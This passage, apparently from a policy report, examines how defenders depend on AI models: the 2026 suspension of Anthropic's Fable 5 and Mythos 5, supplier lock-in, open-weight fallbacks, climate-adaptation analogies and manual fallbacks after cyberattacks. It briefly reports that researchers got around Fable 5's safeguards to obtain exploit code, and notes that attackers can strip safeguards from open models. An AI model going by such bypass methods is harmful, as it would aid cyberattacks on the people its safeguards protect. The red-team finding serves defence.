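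A company can fall back on an old version of a defence only if it has kept one, as Cloudflare did with its bot file. A company that sends its data to a supplier's model over the internet has no copy of the model, so its defence stops if the supplier switches the model off.

### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, could use it.

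Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026).

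The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their method got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that other models, including some of its own older ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and concluded that the method had revealed nothing unique to its newest models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Commerce Department's testing centre later agreed that the model's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

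On 26 June a second letter from the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the exemption covered roughly 100 US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable, according to *Fortune* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to the rest of the Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

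Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, itself a defensive AI system, that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the tool developers got back is slightly less useful for finding mistakes in their own code.

### What defenders lost

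Glasswing had grown to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The order applied directly to its foreign members. South Korea's science ministry spent the following days trying to find out what the order meant for the Korean members, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*.

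The order also affected the US government's defenders. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA, the country's electronic intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5, and cites an unnamed official as saying that the agency's red teams had lost access to Mythos too. These teams try to break into the government's networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Their permission to use Mythos came through Glasswing, so it lapsed along with everyone else's. Another source said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under separate arrangements.

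More than 125 security experts signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders" while China's models were only months behind. They also argued that other available models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi, could do what had alarmed the government. According to SC Media, Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, objected that these claims contradict each other, because defenders had lost little if other models were as good. He added that most defenders would never have had access to Mythos.

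Korman's objection is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. The letter compared other models with what Fable 5 did after Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards, which was fairly routine code review. That comparison does not cover the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. The NSA's red teams probably lost something they could not easily replace, but a software company that used Fable 5 to check its code could switch to another model the same evening if it had a contract with another supplier and tools that could work with either model.

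The episode is a poor test of dependence because both models had been available for only three days, too short a time for almost anyone to reorganise their work around them, let alone lose the skill to do without them. Glasswing members had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, since April, but even two months is too short for most teams to forget how they worked before. Anthropic's accounts of the episode do not mention any attack that succeeded because defenders lacked the models. Withdrawing a model that had sorted a bank's alerts for four years would be a much better test of dependence, but also much more dangerous.

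### A risk that is mostly still to come

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the withdrawal turned a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one. A government can issue an administrative order that switches off, without notice, a model that companies use over the internet, and the customers usually have no claim under their contracts. Companies that reached the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic. Using the same model through several clouds therefore gives no protection against this kind of loss.

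Most continuity plans assume that a supplier whose service fails will try to restore it. They had not allowed for a case like Anthropic's, in which the company wanted to restore its models but could not legally do so. Rules that require banks to plan for losing a supplier would help, if the plans do not depend on the supplier's cooperation.

But Woodward and Rogoyski describe the exposure as "prospective rather than immediate" and expect it to grow as models improve. Most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords, which a company can fix without a frontier model. Their analysis covers general-purpose models from a few large companies, not the specialised ones inside many security products. The order would not have affected a bank that runs its own fraud model on its own computers.

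One objection to their argument is that the June order may have been a one-off. The government partly reversed it within two weeks, and American AI companies earn so much abroad that they have a strong reason to lobby against another such order. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse powers they have tried. They compare AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, at great expense, although the United States was its ally.

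Another objection is that export controls on software do not last, because the knowledge spreads. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely dropped the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this but point out that a control can fail slowly, and that defenders suffer if they go without the best models for a year.

### When a supplier loses interest

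Suppliers also close services for ordinary business reasons. Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses machine learning to score how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. News sites and forums use the scores to decide which comments moderators see first. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026.

Because users had notice, this is much less dangerous than the June order. A newspaper has had months to test a replacement, while Anthropic's customers had no time to do so. It is unclear how many of Perspective's users have already moved. They can buy moderation from another company, run an openly available classifier themselves, or go back to word lists and human moderators. A site that switches to another model will have to reset its thresholds, as a bank would with a new fraud model. A small forum with one volunteer moderator may find it easier to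 close its comments.

Many researchers have also used Perspective to measure how often language models produce offensive text. Once it closes, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements exactly, so it will be harder to tell whether newer models have improved.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

A company can protect itself from losing a hosted model by keeping a copy of an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can keep running the model whatever the developer or a government later decides. If updates stop, the company can keep using the outdated version, which a hosted model does not allow.

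Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different countries, and keep an open-weight model as a further fallback. Organisations should store their own copy of the weights, own or reserve enough computing power to run the model, and regularly practise switching. Where possible, contracts should require notice before a supplier withdraws a model. A repeat of June 2026 would then weaken their defences but not remove them.

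How much worse a weaker model performs depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski think that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding what to patch first often do not need the best model, though finding new flaws may. In July 2026, British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights.

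| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Recent browser flaws that the model exploited fully, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step intrusion | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete intrusions in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

These tests measure the ability to attack, but a model that can exploit a flaw can also show a defender which flaws matter. The gap is large, but the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the results in the table. A company that had to fall back from the best closed model to Kimi K3 would keep most of its routine defence but lose much of its ability to find serious flaws before attackers did.

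Running a model also costs much more than owning its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could build enough capacity for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A state could afford that, but a medium-sized bank would more likely rent the model from a cloud company, and a government could also order that company to stop providing it. Smaller open models cost less to run but are further behind the leading models.

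Open weights may become less freely available. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a joint statement defending open models. They argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. The United States could deprive a country like Britain of both its main defence and its fallback by restricting access to its own closed models and its allies' use of Chinese open ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to download the weights while they lawfully can.

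Attackers can download open models too, train out the safeguards and use them to attack, and no supplier can cut them off. They can also practise evading an open model in private, which is harder with a hosted model whose supplier watches for suspicious use. If many banks kept the same open model in reserve, criminals could look for its blind spots in advance and wait until the banks had to switch to it.

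## What lock-in in climate adaptation shows about defensive AI

A bank that keeps an open model in reserve can change suppliers, but it may still be unable to do without AI. Coastal planners face a similar problem. People build a sea wall, a town grows behind it, and eventually they can't safely remove the wall or let it decay. Climate researchers have studied how this happens and how planners might avoid it.

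Maladaptation is a measure that was supposed to reduce vulnerability to climate change but ends up increasing it or shifting it to someone else. Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren (2025), in *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?*, reviewed 86 publications and found no universally accepted definition. A definition from 2010 covers any such measure that harms other places or groups, as when a dam protects one town but worsens floods along the rest of the river. By that definition, a fraud model would be maladaptive if it drove criminals to a rival bank, and so would a burglar alarm that sent the burglar next door. For dependence, a narrower part of the idea matters more, namely that a measure can protect people now but leave them less able to cope or change course later.

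In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported more evidence of maladaptation. Its *Summary for Policymakers* concludes with high confidence that some responses to climate change lock in vulnerability, exposure and risk that are difficult and expensive to change. It gives the example of seawalls, which reduce damage in the short term but can increase exposure in the long term unless they are part of a wider plan.

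Adaptation seems to backfire in a minority of cases. *'Maladaptation'* (Hood, 2022) reports that the IPCC cites a study of more than 300 initiatives, of which one-third may have unintended negative consequences. Even a measure with a bad collective effect can be right for the people who use it. The IPCC calls air conditioning maladaptive for society because it uses so much energy and heats dense cities further, but hospitals are still right to use it in a heatwave, since it saves lives.

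Siebenhüner, Grothmann and colleagues, in *Lock-Ins in Climate Adaptation Governance* (2021), describe lock-in as a state in which past choices leave decision-makers few options. They stress that it can be good or bad, and cite a review that credits lock-in with protecting Germany's move to renewable energy from being dismantled. Dependence on defensive AI would likewise do little harm if the AI were good and nobody ever needed to go back to doing without it.

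### The wall and the houses behind it

After a severe flood in 1953, the Netherlands spent more than four decades building dams, dykes and storm surge barriers. Embankments now enclose 62% of its urban area. De Botselier, Groen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* that these defences create a false sense of security about sea-level rise after 2050. Investment in low-lying areas therefore continues. For example, two nuclear plants are planned in the flood-prone province of Zeeland, seemingly with little thought about extreme sea-level rise.

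Each new building behind a flood wall strengthens the case for maintaining the wall, which then encourages more building. Flood researchers call this the levee effect, and PreventionWeb's *When climate adaptation backfires* explains that losses can be higher than without the defence.

Suppose a village of 100 houses floods one year in ten, and each flood destroys every house. The average loss is ten houses a year. A wall cuts the chance of a flood to one in a hundred a year, so the average loss falls to one house a year. If the village then grows to 1,500 houses, the average loss rises to 15, and a single flood destroys 1,500 houses instead of 100. The wall may still have been worth building, since 1,400 more households have somewhere to live, but the village now depends on it.

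### What keeps a sea defence in place

Money is part of the reason for lock-in. A government that spends money on a dam cannot spend it on anything else, and the companies that build dams get better at it, so the next dam looks like a better bargain than an untried alternative. The Dutch protect much of their coast by adding sand to beaches and dunes. De Botselier and colleagues point out that the unit cost of sand falls as the volume rises, which gives planners a reason to use more of it.

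Rules can favour the existing defence too. Groen, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Re-examining policy stability in climate adaptation through a lock-in perspective*, studied coastal policy in England and in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. England's funding formula gives weight to the people and property that a scheme protects, so building behind a wall improves the wall's score the next time it needs money. Insurers have also helped to keep the walls up by agreeing, for decades, to cover high-risk homes only if the government kept investing in flood defences.

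Professions develop around a defence. In Schleswig-Holstein, many of the officials in charge of coastal defence trained as coastal or hydrologic engineers, and they help to decide what researchers study. Construction firms and local jobs depend on the dikes. According to one regional saying, whoever doesn't support dikes must go. Planners proposed moving a dike inland near the town of Husum to create salt marsh, but residents rejected the plan despite its economic and ecological benefits.

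Investment in alternatives falls as well. Siebenhüner and colleagues explain that people who trust a defence give less thought to protecting themselves, which makes them depend on it even more. Jager, Alexander and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Unpacking adaptation lock-ins* that lock-ins both cause maladaptation and result from it. In the levee effect, for example, a levee encourages people to build houses behind it, and the need to protect those houses then justifies keeping the levee.

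### Counterparts in defensive AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between lock-in in climate adaptation and dependence on defensive AI. Bernardi and colleagues borrow climate policy's distinction between mitigation and adaptation, but their framework has no category for adaptation that backfires. *Governing the unprecedented climate lessons to AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that climate researchers have spent years learning to recognise lock-in and that writers on advanced AI rarely draw the parallel. The essay is about AI governance in general. The counterparts in the table are therefore inferences, and only some have supporting evidence.

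| What holds a defence in place | Possible counterpart in defensive AI | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Money and effort already spent | A bank has fitted its thresholds and procedures to one fraud model, so changing it is slow and costly | Weak. Different models do give different scores, but the cost of switching is unknown |
| Rules and funding | Regulators and insurers come to expect AI defences, so a firm that drops them has to justify itself | Partial for regulators, who already advise financial firms to consider such defences. Conjecture for insurers |
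| Professions | Security staff learn to supervise AI, and few newcomers learn to work without it | Partial. A survey links AI to cuts in analyst roles, but nobody has measured the lost skill |
| Falling investment in alternatives | Platforms keep too few moderators to take over from their classifiers | Good. TikTok has cut its European moderators sharply |
| A sense of safety | A bank allows larger instant transfers because its fraud model is good | Conjecture |

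TikTok's cuts to its moderation staff are the best-supported parallel, but the comparison is imperfect. The moderators could not have replaced the company's classifiers even before the cuts, so TikTok did not give up a working alternative the way a town does when it builds over its flood plain.

Evidence on switching is also hard to interpret because customers who return to a provider may be locked in or may prefer its service despite an outage. Some websites that left Cloudflare during its outage in November 2025 returned within hours, and either explanation could apply to them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see whether customers stay when a rival offers something better.

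The sense of safety could do the most damage, because it leads people to put more at stake. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent transfers a week, each for the most the bank allows. With a limit of £1,000 and no fraud model, the bank's customers lose £1 million a week. The bank then buys a model that stops 80% of the frauds, and it raises the limit to £4,000 because customers want to pay for cars and building work. Losses fall to £800,000 a week, so the change looks like a success. But if the model fails, customers lose £4 million a week, four times as much as before the bank had the model.

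A bank that has raised its payment limit because it trusts its fraud model can reverse course more easily than a town can move its houses, since it can cut the limit the day the model fails. The cut would hurt customers who rely on large instant payments, such as a family due to complete a house purchase that afternoon. Whether banks raise limits because they trust their models is an open question. They may do so because competitors do or because the law requires faster payments. Regulators could check by comparing when banks raised their limits with when they improved their models.

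National defences could have a similar effect on small firms. If Britain builds its planned Cyber Shield, a firm that believes the state is guarding its network might put off installing security updates. Groen and colleagues found something close to this on the English coast, where residents expect the state to defend them although they have no legal right to flood protection. For AI, this effect remains a guess. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) warns that progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, might also make people feel secure and skip other precautions, but it presents this as a possibility that researchers have not observed.

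A dike protects a whole stretch of coast, and Siebenhüner and colleagues note that an adjustment in one place affects the communities on either side. A village can't remove its own section without flooding its neighbours. Defensive AI has no good counterpart to this dependence between neighbours. A bank can drop a shared fraud model without making it any worse for the other banks, so banks should find it easier to leave one at a time, before a failure forces them all to leave together.

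### Where the comparison breaks down

Software can be changed much faster than dikes. Schleswig-Holstein can alter at most 3.6 km of dike a year, after about 15 years of planning, so it would need more than a century to rebuild all 407 km on its North Sea coast. By contrast, Cloudflare restored its old bot file within hours, and a bank that has already tested a second fraud model could perhaps switch to it in an afternoon.

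The Dutch are locked in by expertise and trust as well as by concrete. The sea washes away the sand that engineers add to the coast, so they have to keep adding more. In principle, the government could choose a different approach each time, but it keeps choosing sand. The national water agency is very good at this work, and one expert interviewed by De Botselier and colleagues described "almost blind faith" in the agency's expertise. Institutions that rely on defensive AI could likewise stop considering whether to replace their software, even if replacing it were easy.

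AI also improves, whereas a wall stays the same height until somebody raises it. A bank that can't return to its old rules has lost little if its fraud model gets better every year. This is the best argument for seeing dependence on AI as a good lock-in. However, a better model only makes the bank need a fallback less often. It doesn't reduce the bank's losses when the model becomes unavailable. The models that defenders lost in June 2026 were Anthropic's newest. A better model also gives managers more reason to stop training staff, as Gan and Gan showed in their model of human checkers.

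Unlike the sea, attackers look for weak points. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on academic publishing, describes how tools for detecting AI-written or manipulated work can motivate evasion. Sophisticated users may adapt while ordinary users are still falsely flagged. A bank's attackers also adapt, so the bank needs constant updates to its defenses, which tie it more closely to its supplier. But each update is also a chance to reconsider the supplier, and coastal planners get few such chances.

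Attackers also give less warning. Sea levels rise over decades and scientists can measure them, so the Netherlands has time to correct a mistake, if it chooses to use it. If a bank's fraud model fails, criminals may notice within days, before the bank has time to fix it.

Expertise is the closest match to the concrete structures used in climate adaptation, because it is slow to replace. If a senior fraud analyst needs five years of practice, a bank that stops training juniors and later changes its mind will wait five years for its first new senior analyst, even if it can replace its software quickly. The five years are only an illustration, since no published study measures how long a bank or a security team would need to rebuild its skills.

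Dutch planning offers a rough parallel. The government abolished its national ministry for spatial planning in 2010, partly to save money and partly because the ministry had a reputation for red tape. About a decade later, experts told De Botselier and colleagues that the national government had limited influence and expertise in deciding where people should build. The government had also handed many planning duties to provinces and towns, so the closure doesn't explain the whole loss. It can still legally overrule local plans for flood safety, but it has lost much of the knowledge it needs to use that power well. A bank whose staff can override the fraud model, but no longer know when they should, would be in much the same position.

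### What climate planners recommend

The IPCC recommends flexible plans that keep options open and start with "low-regret" measures, which bring a net benefit today and across a range of possible futures. Climate researchers add more specific advice, some of which gives stronger support than the rest for keeping non-AI backups.

The advice to take reversible steps offers the strongest support. Siebenhüner and colleagues describe a shift in water management towards softer measures, such as changing household behaviour, which need less investment and which planners can undo. A bank that adopts a fraud model can reverse that step only if the fixed rules and trained staff that the model replaced are still able to do the job, even though it can switch the model off in a minute.

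Planners also recommend mixing measures. According to the IPCC, coastal towns do best when they prepare well ahead and combine or sequence protection, changes to buildings, building out into the sea and planned relocation. After floods in 1993 and 1995, the Dutch programme Room for the River made space for rivers to carry more water while improving the surrounding land. Local governments could propose their own projects if these met the same targets, although few succeeded.

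This supports redundancy, but not necessarily a backup without AI, since a bank that ran two models could claim to have a mixture. Two models tend to miss many of the same attacks, however, so a different type of measure should add more protection. A limit on transfers, like keeping houses off the flood plain, reduces what there is to lose. The rule that local governments could substitute their own projects suggests how regulators might act. They could cap the fraud that a bank may let through without its AI and leave the bank to decide how to stay below the cap.

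Higuera Roa and colleagues want planners to look for harmful side effects before they build anything, when changing the design is still cheap. An institution could do the same before it cuts the staff or rules that its AI replaces, by asking who would take over and how quickly. This supports non-AI redundancy only conditionally, because an honest assessor might conclude that a fallback would cost more than it saved. The result also depends on the period assessed. A sea wall can look excellent over ten years and poor over eighty, and a ten-year assessment of the twenty banks that shared one AI in the earlier example would probably show no failure.

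An assessment can also miss harm that builds up in small steps. Siebenhüner and colleagues describe how British road planners assessed upgrades to a single route piece by piece, in successive public inquiries, so that many of the cumulative environmental effects never came up. A security team that loses 5% of its staff each year might pass every annual assessment and still be 40% smaller after ten years. Assessors would need to compare the team with how it was before it adopted the AI, rather than with the previous year.

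The last piece of advice is to decide in advance when to reconsider. In 2013, the water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues proposed that planners set out a long-term vision, commit only to short-term actions and agree on a framework to guide later decisions. Dutch coastal policy partly follows this approach, with a review every six years, but regular reviews have not been enough. The 2021 review did not significantly change the policy for 2050, although newer research suggested that many defences could become inadequate after that year. The next major review is due in 2027.

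AI policy has a similar gap. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) urges policymakers to borrow adaptive management from climate and environmental policy. It notes that prominent AI governance frameworks allow for revision but don't specify what information should prompt one. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that society monitor each adaptation and then expand, change or drop it, but they don't say which results should lead to which decision.

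A bank could fill this gap by testing its fraud team without AI every year and agreeing in advance on the score at which it must restore manual practice. Of all the climate advice, this does the most to keep a non-AI fallback working, because the bank learns of the decline while it still has skilled people to train others. The score has to allow for retraining time. If a team must catch at least half of the test frauds, loses five percentage points a year and needs two years to recover, the bank has to act when the score falls to 60%.

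Setting the score in advance might also help politically. Officials at a Dutch water board told De Botselier and colleagues that elected politicians sometimes avoid talking about extreme sea-level rise for fear of being accused of fearmongering. A security manager who asks for money to practise working without an AI that has never failed could face the same accusation. With an agreed score, the manager could justify the request with a test result instead of predicting a disaster.

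## Can a non-AI fallback work, and what does it cost?

A bank can use a yearly test without AI to check whether its staff can still do the work, but not whether they could cope in a real failure. Nobody seems to have published an account of a bank or security team that lost its defensive AI for weeks and went back to older methods. The nearest evidence comes from power companies, an aluminium maker and hospitals that had to work by hand after cyberattacks disabled their ordinary computers.

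### Restoring power in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They took over the operators' workstations and used the companies' own software to open circuit breakers, disconnecting at least 27 substations. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) gives the number as more than 50. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that pass commands to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering their workstations.

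The companies sent staff to the substations to switch the equipment to manual and close the breakers. Every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. This was possible because the breakers still had manual controls, the companies still had field staff, and the number of sites was manageable. Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, lost 30 substations that served 80,000 customers.

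The Ukrainian companies were still running their networks under constraints two months later, and SANS warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore much of their system manually. The job also suited people because staff knew that the breakers should be closed and could see when they had succeeded. A security analyst who opens an alert, by contrast, doesn't know the right answer in advance and may never learn it. The Ukrainian case is therefore better evidence for manual controls than for manual detection.

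### Making aluminium with pen and paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them, hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. Hydro refused to pay. It shut down its network in 40 countries and spent weeks and months rebuilding its systems from backups that did not depend on its main IT platform, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*.

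Most factories could keep producing because their machines did not rely directly on that platform. But staff could no longer see what customers had ordered, and some searched wastepaper baskets for old printouts. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium ran almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out every order on Monday mornings.

Hydro's smelters kept up near-normal production with more manual work, but the division that makes components for carmakers and builders was running at half capacity two days after the attack (Insurance Journal, 2019). By 28 March, three of the division's four units averaged 80–85% of normal output and the fourth was at 40–50% (Hydro, 2019). A week later the division was close to normal, but the company was still behind with billing and reporting (Claims Journal, 2019).

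Working by hand took a lot of labour. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes a Hydro plant where salespeople who could not use their computers put on safety gear and carried paper orders to the machines. Some equipment was so automated that no current employee had ever run it manually, so retired employees came back to help. Hydro estimated the total cost of the attack at about 800 million Norwegian kroner. It is not known how much more the company would have lost without its backups, the paper orders and the retired employees.

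### Hospitals on paper

The University of Mississippi Medical Center shut down its network after an attack on 19 February 2026. It closed its clinics, except for a dialysis clinic, and cancelled elective procedures, according to *Update on UMMC cyberattack* (Woodward, 2026). Its hospitals and emergency departments stayed open, with staff using binders instead of computers. Some doctors had trained on paper charts decades ago, but many other staff had a lot to learn (UMMC, 2026). The clinics resumed normal service on 2 March, 11 days after the attack (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

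Other hospitals have needed longer. Ascension, a large American hospital group, lost access to its electronic records on 8 May 2024 and took until 14 June to restore them across its network. The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care* quotes an expert who said most hospitals' emergency plans treat one to three days as a long outage. Ascension said its staff had trained for such disruptions, but one of them said he had "no training".

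American hospitals hit by ransomware stayed open by using paper records, but their patients fared worse. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34–38%. If three in a hundred such patients would normally die, about four did. This increase reflects all the effects of an attack, so it does not measure the danger of paper records alone.

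Some tasks can't be done well on paper. During a 2020 attack, a Vermont laboratory that ran about 8,000 tests a day could write out its results and carry them to specialists (Fortune, 2020). But staff can't watch every monitor at once when the network that carries the signals fails. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) links fetal deaths to such failures. It catalogues 316 harms, more than half of them from Reddit posts, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

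### How many analysts would it take?

The hospitals coped partly by postponing work, which a security team can't do, because intruders don't wait. The number of people it would need without AI is:

analysts = (alerts per day × minutes per alert ÷ working minutes per shift) × (365 ÷ shifts per analyst per year)

The table assumes 3,000 alerts a day, about what surveys report for a busy centre. Each analyst handles alerts for six hours a shift and works 220 shifts a year.

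| Minutes per alert | Hours of work a day | Analysts on duty each day | Analysts employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 150 | 25 | 41 |
| 10 | 500 | 83 | 138 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 250 | 415 |

If each alert takes ten minutes and each analyst costs £50,000 a year, the full team would cost £6.9 million a year. The analysts would have little to do while the AI was running, so they would also lose practice.

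A team of ten would have about six people on duty and could check 217 alerts a day, or 7% of the total. If it picked alerts at random, it would find about 7% of the real intrusions. Fixed rules that put the alerts most likely to be real first could raise that share a good deal, so a small team needs good rules as well as skill.

Firms could share a reserve of analysts, which would work well if their defences failed at different times. But if 20 firms use the same AI and share 100 analysts, each firm gets only five when that AI fails.

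### Fallbacks that need few people

A better approach is to reduce the number of decisions that anyone has to make, or the damage that a wrong one can do.

Suppose a bank loses its fraud model on a day when criminals attempt £1 million of fraudulent transfers, of which £150,000 is in payments under £500. If the bank holds every larger transfer until the model is back, it limits the loss to £150,000, but honest customers have to wait too. If it releases the transfers after 24 hours, it relies on victims realising in time that they have been tricked. If those who do account for a third of the money held, the loss is about £717,000. A 24-hour delay therefore prevents much less fraud than holding transfers until the model is back, although customers will tolerate it for longer.

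Offline backups preserve information but cannot replace judgement. Hydro used them to rebuild its systems, but they would not have helped it identify dangerous emails. A bank could usefully keep offline copies of its last set of fixed rules and its list of known scammer accounts, ready to load if the model fails.

Operators of power stations or water plants can cut their control equipment off from other networks. In July 2026 the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026), and its Australian counterpart published a guide to doing this. According to TechInformed, CISA wants operators to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months, and to assume that the internet and their suppliers may be unreliable. An isolated plant can't reach an AI model that a supplier runs over the internet, so an isolation plan has to work without that model.

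Physical controls go further. Idaho National Laboratory, which does research for the US Department of Energy, has developed a method called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Its *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document* (2023) describes how a team first ranks the events that would do the most damage. The team then works out how the organisation delivers the functions at stake and how an attacker could sabotage them, and changes the design to prevent a digital attack from causing the worst outcomes.

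Some fallbacks are analog or manual controls that can physically interrupt a sabotaged process (Industrial Cyber, *CIE and CCE methodologies can deliver engineered industrial systems*). For example, a mechanical valve opens when a boiler's pressure gets too high, whatever the software does. A bank's nearest equivalent is a transfer limit that the payment system enforces and a fooled fraud model can't override.

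In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues that such redesign is becoming better value because it is a one-time investment, while the cost of fighting attackers keeps rising. He works for the laboratory that promotes the method, and he gives no figures.

If their AI moderation fails, platforms can temporarily limit what their products do. TikTok has too few European moderators to review more than a tiny share of uploads, so publishing only reviewed videos would amount to closing the service. It could instead let people post as usual but stop recommending unreviewed videos to strangers, so that moderators could concentrate on the few videos with large audiences. It could also switch off live streaming, which moderators cannot review before it airs. Creators would lose viewers and income during the outage.

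Cash needs no fraud model. If banks had to suspend card payments, people with banknotes could still buy food. But a family can't easily buy a house with cash, and a bank in trouble may not be able to keep its cash machines running. Cash therefore helps most if people already have some at home and shops still accept it.

### When a fallback pays for itself

A fallback is worth having, on average, if:

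yearly cost < chance of failure in a year × loss avoided

In the earlier example, 20 banks share one AI that has a 1% chance of failing each year, and a failure costs them 2,000. Suppose transfer limits and offline rules would cut that loss to 400. This fallback would save 1,600 per failure, or an average of 16 a year. If it costs 5 a year, it saves much more than it costs, while the reserve of analysts in the same example only broke even.

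The table shows the most that the banks should pay each year to cut the loss from 2,000 to 400.

| Chance of failure each year | If the fallback always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3% | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 16 | 8 |
| 3% | 48 | 24 |

Nobody knows the true chance of failure, but a fallback that costs 5 and always works breaks even at a yearly chance of about 0.31%, or one failure in 320 years. The banks only have to decide whether failures are likely to be more common than that.

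The banks should pay more than the table suggests if one huge loss does more harm than many small ones. They should also count the cost of false alarms. If they switch to the fallback unnecessarily once every five years, at a cost of 10 in delayed payments each time, that adds 2 to the fallback's yearly cost.

Fallbacks that take very little time are easy to justify. Printing orders for half an hour a week would take the sales manager in Belgium 26 hours a year. If an attack would otherwise leave 100 people at a plant idle for a week, or 4,000 hours, printing the orders would save time overall if such attacks happened more than about once in 150 years.

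### Fallbacks that nobody uses

An unused fallback may not work when someone needs it. Hydro had to rely on pensioners, and it can't do so indefinitely, because the next generation of pensioners will have worked with automated machines. As doctors who trained with paper records retire, hospitals face the same problem. Fixed rules don't depend on staff keeping their skills, but criminals change their methods, so rules written five years ago may stop very little.

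Drills can be worth more than they cost. Suppose the banks' fallback costs 5 a year and, without drills, has only a 30% chance of working. It then saves 4.8 a year on average, which is less than it costs. If drills costing another 2 a year raise the chance to 80%, the fallback saves 12.8 for a total cost of 7. In this example, paying for the fallback without the drills is worse than paying for both or neither.

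The most reliable fallbacks are part of ordinary work. The Belgian printouts were useful because the sales manager made them every Monday, so they were never more than a week old. Similarly, a bank could check 1% of its small payments each day with the fixed rules alone, choosing the payments at random so that criminals couldn't predict which ones would skip the model. Staff would see how much fraud the rules missed and could keep the rules up to date, but the bank would lose slightly more to fraud.

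### Backups as a way in

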